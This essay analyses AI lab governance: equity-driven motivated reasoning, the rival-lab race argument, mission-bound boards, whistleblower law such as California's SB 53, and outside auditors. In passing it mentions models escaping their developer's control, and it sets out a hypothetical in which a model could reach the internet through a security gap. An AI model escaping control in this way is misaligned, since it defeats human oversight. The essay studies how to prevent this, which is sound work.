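Motivated reasoning is the tendency to reach the conclusion one wants while sincerely believing one has followed the evidence. It matters here because release decisions depend on ambiguous test results and forecasts.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues used a lawsuit to show that self-interest can bias judgment in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Pairs of students read the same file about a collision between a car and a motorcycle. One played the injured plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before bargaining over a settlement, each guessed what a real judge had awarded and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Plaintiffs still guessed much higher than defendants.

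When students learned their roles before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. Students who knew their role first seem to have weighed each fact differently as they read, depending on whose side it helped. A lab employee is in the same position as those students, because she already owns shares when she reads the test report.

Professionals also tend to favor the side they work for. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes an experiment in which 139 working auditors judged a company's ambiguous accounts. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the rest imagined working for an outside business that dealt with it. The first group was about 30% more likely to decide that the accounts followed the rules. Their only stake was an imaginary client, so a real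 holding worth millions could well have a stronger effect.

Neither experiment involved a danger that could kill the person judging it, so people may judge catastrophic AI risk differently. Evan Hubinger, who has shares in an AI lab, puts the risk above 10%. Nolan compares this with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% in a question about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger leads alignment research, so he is hardly a typical employee, but owning shares has plainly not stopped him from seeing the danger.

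If motivated reasoning affects employees who accept that the technology may kill everyone, it probably affects their judgment about whether their own company should keep building it. The reason lab employees give most often for continuing is that a less careful rival would otherwise build it.

### The less careful rival

The argument is that somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not this company does, and that the other companies are less careful. On this view, the world is safer if this company builds it first, or at least stays close enough to the front to influence the rest. If so, an employee who slows her company down makes a catastrophe more likely.

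The argument that a careful lab should compete so that a careless one doesn't build the system first can be sound, but it depends on the careful lab's chance of winning. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 12% if the careful lab drops out and the careless one builds the system, and 8% if the careful lab builds it without a race. If the careful lab competes, both labs hurry, which adds 2 percentage points whoever wins. The risk is then 10% if the careful lab wins and 14% if it loses, so competing lowers the overall risk only if the careful lab has a better than even chance of winning. With a one in three chance, competing raises the risk from 12% to about 12.7%.

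These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what must be true for the argument to hold. The rival must be likely to build the system at about the same time, the careful lab's precautions must actually reduce the danger, and the benefit of its lead must outweigh the harm from the hurry it causes. A company with the best intentions may do harm if it only shows its rivals what is possible and gives them a reason to spend more.

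Nearly every company can argue for going ahead by pointing to a less careful rival. If five labs are ranked by how careful they are, four can truthfully say that a less careful rival exists, and the least careful will probably dispute the ranking. All five then race, although each might prefer that everyone slowed down. The existence of a less careful rival therefore can't settle whether a particular lab should go ahead. People also tend to favour their own side in such comparisons, as Babcock's students did.

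Someone who sincerely believes the argument should want an agreement that also binds rivals, because it would remove the reason for racing. The July letter is consistent with sincere belief, and so is Anthropic's position in its prospectus. Mowshowitz reads that position as a commitment to host outside evaluators alone, but to do the rest of "pacing" only if the whole industry does. The prospectus also fits the less flattering account. Anthropic tells investors that its core plan is to build AI that improves AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Those rivals can read the prospectus and conclude that they will lose to Anthropic unless they do the same.

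Marks gave two reasons why companies keep building, commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The two usually favour the same decision, so even an honest employee may not know which one motivates her. In a few situations they favour different decisions, and a company's choices there would show whether its fear of competitors is an excuse. A lab that worries mainly about careless rivals should give them its best safety methods for free, even if that helps them sell. It should use a comfortable lead to do extra testing. It should say in advance what evidence about its rivals or its own models would make it stop, and support limits that outsiders can verify, even when those limits would keep it in second place. The argument about competitors is serving as an excuse if a company does none of this and uses the argument to justify going ahead whether it is winning or losing.

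Outsiders can partly check whether OpenAI follows its rule on lowering its safeguards after a rival's dangerous release, because they can see whether the company announced the change.

The argument also has a limit that people who use it sometimes miss. Even if a rival's release would undo 95% of the benefit of her lab's delay, the hypothetical researcher's objection would still avert 4,000 deaths in expectation, at $375 each. Silence is the right choice only if the rival would cancel nearly all the benefit or the delay would itself do harm.

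### Cashed-out wealth, pledges and fear

Defenders of the employees reply that people with money already in the bank are freer to resist. An OpenAI employee who sold $11 million of shares in October 2025 can afford to lose her job. Losing the $5 million in the hypothetical would hurt her much less than it would hurt a recent recruit with a mortgage. This is a good reply, and it implies that pressure from equity could be strongest just before a listing and weaken as staff sell.

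But the same money also makes it easy to leave. Palazzolo raised this possibility on the day of Anthropic's listing in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* A rich employee who dislikes a decision can retire or start a company, which may look more attractive than an internal fight. New recruits, by contrast, still have to earn all their shares.

The second reply is that Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company. At the listing price each held about $19.9 billion, so the pledges come to roughly $111 billion. That is strong evidence that the founders want something other than personal luxury. Giving the shares away will not reduce their control, because their controlling share has no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

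The pledge does less to remove the founders' interest in the share price. Each would keep about $4 billion, and a 10% fall in the shares would take about $11 billion from the causes they mean to support. A generous person might mind that more than a fall in her own fortune. The OpenAI Foundation has the same problem with its stake. A delay would also need the cooperation of thousands of other employees, who aren't bound by the pledges.

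The last reply is that many staff fear for their own lives, so they need no altruism to resist. The fear seems real. But if the researcher in the hypothetical values her life at $10 million, even an objection certain to remove a 10% risk of death would be worth only $1 million to her personally, less than the $1.5 million it costs her. She might value her life at far more, particularly if she is rich, and the objection could then be worth making. With a realistic chance of success, however, fear for oneself justifies only protests that require little personal sacrifice. It can explain why more than a thousand people signed a letter that their own bosses had endorsed. To oppose a release that her chief executive wants, an employee must also care about other people and believe that her objection might work.

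## The case for boards and trusts bound to a mission

An employee's objection to a release is more likely to work if it reaches someone who can stop the release and doesn't own shares in the company. Supporters of mission-bound boards and trusts want to put such people above management, with powers that neither investors nor founders can quietly take back.

### Why people without shares should choose the directors

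Founders who care about safety eventually retire, change their minds or run short of money, but investors' shares carry votes whoever owns them. If investors choose the directors, they can use those votes to protect profit, while safety depends on goodwill. A board or trust bound to a safety mission gives some votes to people whose job is to protect safety and who gain nothing when the company moves fast.

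According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's founders saw few outside laws or norms restraining AI companies and wanted a structure that would commit the company to safety while it earned profits. Anthropic chose the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have since chosen their own successors, much as a hospital's directors do, though they must consult the company about new trustees. They can also request information from the company. They serve one-year terms so that their peers reassess them often.

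A trustee without shares has less reason than an employee to read an ambiguous test report optimistically. But she may still approve a fast release because she sincerely agrees with the founders, who believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led commercially.

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explained in 2017 why a company without a board or trust bound to its mission may lose its principles even if most of its shareholders share them. They called this amoral drift, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies the idea to AI companies. Suppose a shareholder would gain $1,000 by selling to a bidder who plans to cut safety, but would give up $5,000 to prevent the harm if the decision were hers alone. If her shares have a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, that chance of preventing the harm is worth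 only 50 cents to her, so she sells. Other shareholders reason the same way. Directors who want to keep their jobs cut safety themselves before a bidder appears. Hart and Zingales's remedies include boards that shareholders cannot easily replace, like those of charitable foundations.

DeepMind's leaders sought this kind of protection after selling the company to Google in 2014. They negotiated for years for a more independent legal structure, arguing that no single corporation should control very powerful AI. One idea was a legal form that nonprofits use. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind's leaders had rare skills and were sincerely worried, but Google owned the shares and paid for the research. Founders who want a board or trust bound to a mission should probably set it up before they sell, while they still have something to bargain with.

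### What Delaware law asks, and who can enforce it

Delaware requires the directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic or OpenAI's business, to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. The law sets no weights. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, point out that directors could give profit a weight of a third, or only 20%. (OpenAI's charter is stricter on safety and security, where directors may consider only the mission.)

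A court will accept how directors balance profit against the mission if they informed themselves and had no personal interest in the outcome, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved the decision. Even directors who fail that test will usually owe no damages unless they had a conflict of interest, so few shareholders will pay to sue.

Few people can bring such a suit. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the mission against profit, and at an unlisted company they need at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, that is about $17 billion. At a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough, and the average Anthropic employee holds far more. So an Anthropic engineer could in principle sue the directors for neglecting the mission, but courts are lenient toward directors, and winning might lower the value of her own shares.

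The public cannot sue over how directors balance profit against the mission. Under the Delaware statute, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Without this rule, anyone could sue over a mission to benefit humanity, including people who want faster AI and people who want it stopped. But the rule leaves enforcement to the shareholders, who gain most when directors neglect the mission.

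Anthropic's trust has a similar weakness. The company can enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. As *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* observes, shareholders might sue trustees who harm the company, but presumably not trustees who allow something profitable but dangerous. A nonprofit such as the OpenAI Foundation answers to state attorneys general, who don't have a shareholder's interest in profit.

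Delaware law therefore allows directors to be careful but does little to require it, so the choice of directors matters more than the wording of the charter. This is the best legal argument for boards and trusts bound to a mission.

### The argument against guardians nobody can remove

Fried and Reiter, two legal scholars at Harvard, begin from the fact that "benefiting humanity" has no agreed measure, so a company cannot write a contract that rewards directors for it, as it can for raising the share price. Their next premise is that guardians who choose their own successors answer to nobody. On these premises, neither pay nor the fear of dismissal holds such guardians to the mission.

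Most critics conclude that such guardians will do too little, because investors, founders and staff will wear them down. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may also do too much, and that if they misjudge a situation they can both hurt investors and bring about the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", but accept that harm to investors is not a failure by itself, since guardians exist partly to put the mission ahead of profit.

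Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians who could override them to protect a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. At the first two, investors had no way to remove the guardians, and both arrangements broke down. OpenAI's did so in the crisis of November 2023. Fried and Reiter conclude that investors take a serious risk unless they can remove the guardians, as a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can.

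The first two premises are hard to dispute. But two breakdowns support a removal clause only if the guardians failed because nobody could remove them, and the Ben & Jerry's case suggests another cause. (Fried discloses past work as an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the paper's disputes.)

### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company, in Vermont in 1978 and ran it for profit and progressive causes. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value. The consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000 and, to secure the deal, accepted an 11-seat board for it. Nine seats went to independent directors, who chose their own successors and could be removed only by each other.

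Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. The independent directors were primarily responsible for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with it.

For two decades the board and Unilever settled their disputes in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The board says it objected that the closure would devastate the local economy, and that Unilever kept the plant open. If that account is right, the board made the owner give up a saving for the sake of the mission, as supporters of such boards hope they will.

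The public conflict concerned Israel, where the businessman Avi Zinger had made and sold the ice cream under licence since the late 1980s. He also sold it in territory outside Israel's 1967 borders. In July 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in that territory. Israeli law prevented Zinger from refusing customers because of where they lived, so the company could not easily end sales in the settlements and continue them in Israel.

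On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC that the announcement did not reflect its position.

At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Seven states sold almost $1 billion of holdings, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth, though Unilever had also published disappointing results around that time. Its chief executive announced his retirement in September 2022, after investors criticised both the company's performance and its politics. The boycott hurt Unilever, but nobody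 can say how much of the loss it caused.

In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit with Zinger by giving him permanent rights to run the business in Israel and the territories, with Hebrew and Arabic branding. The directors had wanted the sales to end, but they could no longer stop them by withholding a licence.

The directors sued in July. In a settlement that December, Unilever agreed to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups and to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. The directors sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had broken the agreement and blocked their public statements. Unilever denied the allegations. In 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had received about $5 million a year, and moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum.

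Magnum then imposed a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which disqualified Mittal and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees. Early in 2026, the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

Fried and Reiter treat this as a failure of guardians with too much power. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) instead describes a parent company that nobody could restrain, which is a more convincing explanation of why the mission failed. The directors couldn't keep the ice cream out of Israel because Unilever could hand the business to Zinger over their objections. They were also easier to remove than everyone had assumed, since Magnum got rid of them by changing the bylaws.

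Fried and Reiter are right that the directors misjudged their own power. They also argue persuasively that a position on Israel lay outside the company's historical mission, which the charter called "nonpartisan" and which had centred on matters such as sustainability, charity and opposition to growth hormones in milk. A guardian of an AI company's safety mission could make either mistake, by stretching the mission to cover a political cause or by starting a fight over a release without the power to win it.

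### What a removal clause would do

A removal clause would have helped Unilever in 2021, because it could have dismissed the directors, or the threat of dismissal might have kept them quiet. But the clause would also have been in force in 2008, when a board that feared dismissal might have let the Waterbury plant close.

Fried told Gioino that he expects guardians under such a clause to "back off" when investors really dislike a plan. Fried and Reiter argue that this won't matter in a true emergency, because few investors would strongly oppose guardians who were protecting humanity from a real danger. Those who did would fear public criticism or government action. They concede that the clause also makes guardians more likely to do too little.

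That concession matters in the hypothetical release from earlier, where a company worth $100 billion can earn $3 billion from a model that might do $500 billion of damage. Once the chance of disaster exceeds 0.6% (3 ÷ 500), the expected damage is larger than the earnings, and guardians should block the release. But the investors can lose only the value of the company, so they profit on average until the chance exceeds 3% (3 ÷ 100). Between 0.6% and 3%, the guardians are right to block the release, but the investors gain by removing them.

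The public most needs guardians in that range, because above 3%, directors who cared only about shareholders would also stop the release. If the possible damage were $5 trillion, the range would start at 0.06%.

Many investors would personally dislike a 2% chance of disaster, but Hart and Zingales's argument suggests that this may not help much, because a small shareholder who doubts that her vote will matter has little reason to feel responsible for the result. Investors would also have to judge the danger without the test results that had alarmed the guardians.

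The details of a removal clause can reduce the problem. If removal takes 85% of the votes, anyone who can gather slightly more than 15% can protect the guardians. If removal takes effect only after six months, guardians can hold back a dangerous model until then, and investors can still remove a board that has taken up an unrelated cause. A narrower mandate would also help keep guardians from taking up unrelated causes, without making them afraid to block a release. A state attorney general could also police guardians who stray from their mission, though Fried and Reiter doubt that attorneys general have the will, the means or the political influence to do it well.

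A removal clause is a sensible protection against eccentric guardians, but it also weakens guardians in the cases where caution costs investors money and mainly benefits everyone else.

### Companies that foundations own

Three companies are too few to show whether boards that appoint themselves usually fail. Northern Europe has many more companies with such boards, because nonprofit foundations there often control ordinary businesses. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) examined 110 such firms in Denmark, where foundations control a quarter of the 100 largest corporations. The foundations' directors choose their own successors, their pay doesn't depend on profit, and nobody else can remove them. Standard economic theory predicts that such directors will waste the owners' money.

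Companies owned by foundations mostly perform no worse than others. Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, compared the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that foundation-owned ones did slightly better than those with personal owners or scattered shareholders. Caspar Rose of Copenhagen Business School found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange were at least as efficient as the rest, measured by either risk-adjusted share returns or accounting returns. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, found that foundation-owned companies also survive longer.

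Some evidence suggests that companies owned by foundations give up profit opportunities or treat people better. In the Nordic countries, they take less risk and grow more slowly than listed companies with ordinary investors, while earning similar accounting profits. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023) reports that they also tend to pay their employees well and dismiss them less often, but adds that success depends on good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted".

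This is good evidence against the idea that directors whom nobody can remove will eventually wreck a company, though weaker evidence that they would stop a profitable but dangerous product. Fried and Reiter explain the difference with two examples. The Hershey Trust, which controls about 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker, uses its income to support a school. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which appoints most of the drug company's directors, pays for medical research and other good causes. Both need their company's profits for this work, so their missions rarely conflict with what investors want, whereas a guardian of AI safety may have to block its company's most profitable product.

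*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarises the Danish research as showing that foundation-owned companies do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as something like owners. It suggests that Anthropic's trustees are unlikely to develop that attitude during one-year terms, and notes that two of the original five had already left. Trustees can serve again, but they need their colleagues' approval every year, which puts them in a poor position to start a long fight.

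### Pressure from staff and suppliers

A clause that lets investors remove a board or trust is only one way commercial interests can defeat it. OpenAI's investors had no such clause in 2023, and the board still lost. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic defended their missions against shareholders, but that the greater threat came from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in future profits.

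An ordinary shareholder who dislikes a decision can sell or complain, but researchers can leave for a rival, and a cloud provider can withhold the computers a lab uses to train its models. Altman told an interviewer in 2023 that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. The OpenAI board could not use its legal powers to replace the staff or the computers.

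The chapter suggests that a lab give employees more shares if it meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. That might work for failures that appear quickly, but such awards usually pay out after about three years, and a catastrophe may come later. Whoever measured safety would also control everyone's pay. The chapter proposes an outside referee like Anthropic's trust for that job, because a board that was itself drifting from its mission could set easy targets.

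Labs could also borrow money and pay staff and suppliers in cash. Legal scholars have proposed bonds that a company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and low-interest loans that turn into shares if it abandons them. Either would leave shareholders financially worse off if the company abandoned those goals. But few investors would lend on such terms, and OpenAI has said that donations and capped profits could not cover the cost of building advanced AI. The chapter concludes that citizens who believe AI seriously threatens society should not leave the problem to companies' private arrangements.

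## The case for outside law: whistleblower rules, auditors and prosecutors

Unlike a charter or trust, a law can bind every competitor at once, and a company that comes to regret it cannot repeal it.

Suppose two labs each have a new model ready. If only one waits three months to release it, that lab loses $3 billion, mostly because its customers go to the other lab. If both wait, customers have no better option, and each lab loses perhaps $500 million. Both chief executives might be willing to give up $500 million for safety, but not $3 billion. A law that makes both labs wait lets them act on a concern they already have. It also stops them from using a less careful rival as an excuse, at least where the law applies to that rival.

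The second advantage, which matters most to safety staff, is that a legal right stays in force when the chief executive changes or the share price falls. A company can give safety staff a budget, a place in the release meeting or a right to publish, but it can withdraw any of these once it becomes expensive.

But a regulator can act only on what it knows, and nearly everything it needs to know about happens inside the companies. People who want outside enforcement therefore usually start by calling for protections for employees who speak up.

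### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which are promises never to criticise the company. The agreements also forbade people to reveal that they had signed, and anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told a Senate committee that September, "You would lose all the equity you had in the company," according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

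Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI forecasting and governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. He expected to lose equity that he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth. After Piper's report, Sam Altman said that he had not known about the clause, that it embarrassed him, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the promises or cancel their equity.

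The threat cost OpenAI nothing because it worked without being carried out. It applied to people who knew the company's safety practices well and no longer had a job there to protect. OpenAI dropped it very quickly once it became public, which is a point in favour of voluntary reform. But the public learned of the clause only because some people were willing to risk a large amount of money, and OpenAI's reversal did not bind any other company.

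In June 2024 Saunders, Kokotajlo and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of the 13 signed anonymously. The signatories asked AI companies not to use agreements that forbid criticism over risks; to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body; to foster a culture that tolerates open criticism; and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed.

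They argued that many of the dangers they feared were legal, but ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes or other violations.

### Who exposes fraud, and what happens to them

The best evidence on whether insiders are worth protecting comes from research on corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, the media 13%, auditors 10%, and the federal securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), 7%.

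In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, resigning under pressure or losing significant responsibilities. Employees who stayed anonymous may have fared better, so the figure probably overstates the danger for whistleblowers as a whole. A frightened employee is still likely to hear about the 82% figure.

Money made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers. Such suits are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Something else about health care may explain part of the gap, but it fits the link that Call and colleagues found between staff stock options and silence.

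A warning about a catastrophe that hasn't happened recovers no money from which to pay the whistleblower a reward. A researcher at an AI lab can earn one only indirectly, by reporting that the company deceived investors about its safety practices. The SEC can then pay the researcher 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, if they exceed $1 million. This route became more important when Anthropic listed its shares, because its prospectus and later reports contain statements to investors that employees can check.

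Protection against retaliation can partly substitute for a reward. Objecting cost the hypothetical researcher from earlier an expected $1.5 million. If she could expect a court to restore 60% of what she lost, the expected cost would fall to $600,000. That is still a lot for a decent person to give up because of a forecast, and the court might take years.

### What SB 53 protects in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first American law written for employees in this position. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

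The strongest protection goes to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger even if nobody has broken a law. The danger must involve a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It must also arise from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

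Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. SB 53 adds violations they can report. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, the general law now protects any employee who tells the authorities that a company has hidden an incident, broken its own framework or misled the public about it. LawAI considers this SB 53's major success.

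SB 53's protection also depends on who receives the report. It covers employees within its scope who go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. It gives them no right to go to a journalist or publish an open letter. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send the person who reported monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom a report accuses. The quarterly sharing helps boards because a chief executive can no longer decide alone which concerns reach the directors.

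An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. These rules help an employee facing a rich employer. The state's own fine for retaliation is much weaker, at no more than $10,000, which is about what OpenAI takes in every six seconds.

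SB 53 also forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making these reports, so OpenAI could not use an agreement like its old one to stop a safety researcher from going to the attorney general. It might still use one against somebody who talked to a newspaper. The law's definition of a covered employee also does not mention former employees, whom OpenAI's agreements targeted.

Early versions of SB 53 protected every employee, contractor, officer and board member, according to San Francisco Public Press, but legislators narrowed the protections between 2 and 5 September 2025, after talks with the industry. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the result as a balance, saying that the more people the law protected, the more of them might use it unfairly against companies, which also worried about their trade secrets. The worry about secrets seems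 weak for reports that go only to authorities, because SB 53 exempts those reports from California's public records law.

A covered employee can report a foreseeable catastrophe before anybody is hurt, so the newspaper goes too far in the other direction when it presents the law as protecting almost nobody until harm has occurred. But she has to judge whether a new kind of danger could kill more than 50 people at once, which is hard. LawAI expects this to deter people from reporting, and points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify.

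It is also unclear what a valid report would achieve. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has not broken the law, and the state emergency office that receives incident reports has no clear power to make a company change anything. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of employees' reports, which should at least show whether people are using the law.

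### Protection in Europe and the bill in Congress

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers many more people. It protects contractors, job applicants, shareholders and board members as well as employees, along with relatives and colleagues who might suffer because of a report. LawAI considers California's lack of protection for relatives a serious gap, because couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

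EU law protects whistleblowers who go straight to a public authority. It also protects those who go to the press if the authority does nothing within three months (six in some cases), or if they have reasonable grounds to think the public is in imminent danger. The EU's AI Act applies these protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

The directive protects employees who report a danger only if they are also reporting a breach of EU law. On paper, that is narrower than the right California gives safety staff. The difference may be small in practice, because the AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignores a grave danger may well be breaching it. A bigger limitation is that these rights protect an employee in Paris or Dublin much better than one in San Francisco, whose employer would defend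 itself in an American court.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect people who report AI security flaws and violations, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and workers who suffered retaliation could win back their jobs and receive double their lost pay.

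Twenty-two groups have endorsed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Senator Chuck Grassley's office argues in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements deter employees from approaching the government. As of June 2026, the bill had not left its first Senate committee, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, although the companies it would cover had changed considerably in the meantime.

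### An engineer outside the safety team

A hypothetical engineer in San Francisco maintains the computers her lab uses to train its models. She discovers that one stolen password would let a model inside the lab reach the open internet. No model has done so. The lab has had no reportable incident, has made no false statement and has followed its framework, which doesn't cover this kind of access. Her manager agrees that the weakness exists but wants to wait until after the next release to fix it.

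Her protection under SB 53 depends on whether she is a covered employee. On a broad reading she is, because anyone who works on network security helps to address the risk of a model escaping. A narrow reading covers only the safety team, or part of it. LawAI thinks a court may have to settle the question, but she must decide whether to report before then, with her job at stake.

If she isn't covered, she needs to point to a broken law. She believes the danger is serious but lawful, so California's whistleblower rules would not stop the lab from dismissing her for reporting it to the attorney general, even if she were right.

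An employee could look for a promise that the lab has broken, since breaking its own published framework would violate SB 53. But this gives companies a reason to promise less, which leaves employees fewer violations to find. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, describes the Frontier Governance Framework, which the company wrote for SB 53 and European rules, as a weaker version of its Preparedness Framework. The newer document applies largely to models that OpenAI releases to outsiders. Under it, OpenAI "may" seek outside input, while the older document provides for outside evaluations.

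Or she could tell a colleague on the safety team and leave the report to him. He would be protected if he had reasonable cause to believe the danger was catastrophic. But he would have to rely on her account of a network he doesn't run, and he would be taking the risk in her place. Even if he made the report, the attorney general could question the lab but might have no power to make it fix a weakness that breaks no law.

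She would be better protected in New York or Paris. New York protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", without California's threshold of 50 people. In Paris she could argue that the lab had failed to reduce a systemic risk. The federal bill would probably cover her as well. It makes little sense for her right to report the same danger to depend on where she works or her job title.

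California could solve much of the problem without a new law. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch argue that the protections look inadequate as written but that the state could fix this through how it interprets them. The attorney general could publish a broad reading of "covered employee" now, although a court might later reject it. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) credits the law with making companies post notices of employees' rights. These notices would be much more useful if employees could learn from them whether they are covered.

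### Auditors whom the companies hire

An outside inspector could find the engineer's password problem without anyone risking their career. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the accord, as Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #83* (2026). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

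The Accord contained four commitments but no dates. On 3 December the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

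All of this remains voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. The internal teams will make little difference at OpenAI or Anthropic, which have employed safety staff for years. The auditors could make more, depending on who chooses and pays them, what they are allowed to see, and what happens if they object.

Under the commitment, each company hires its own auditor, which normally means choosing and paying the firm. An auditor who wants the contract again next year has a reason to be agreeable. In the experiment by Bazerman and colleagues, auditors were lenient even towards an imaginary client.

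A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the remedy. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept choosing and paying its own auditors. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some measurements. Auditors in the second group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories in that group then polluted less.

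This is strong evidence that the arrangement matters, because chance decided which plants got which kind of auditor. It can't separate the effects of randomly assigning auditors, paying them centrally and repeating checks, since the plants got all three together. Smoke is also easier to measure than the chance that a model will escape control, and a vague standard makes it easier for a friendly auditor to be lenient.

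AI companies could copy most of the scheme. Each could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign the auditors and pay a second team to repeat a sample of their tests. Random assignment would be harder because few firms are qualified, particularly if most of them also want consulting work from the labs. Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If that board assigned the auditors, the companies would at least not choose their own.

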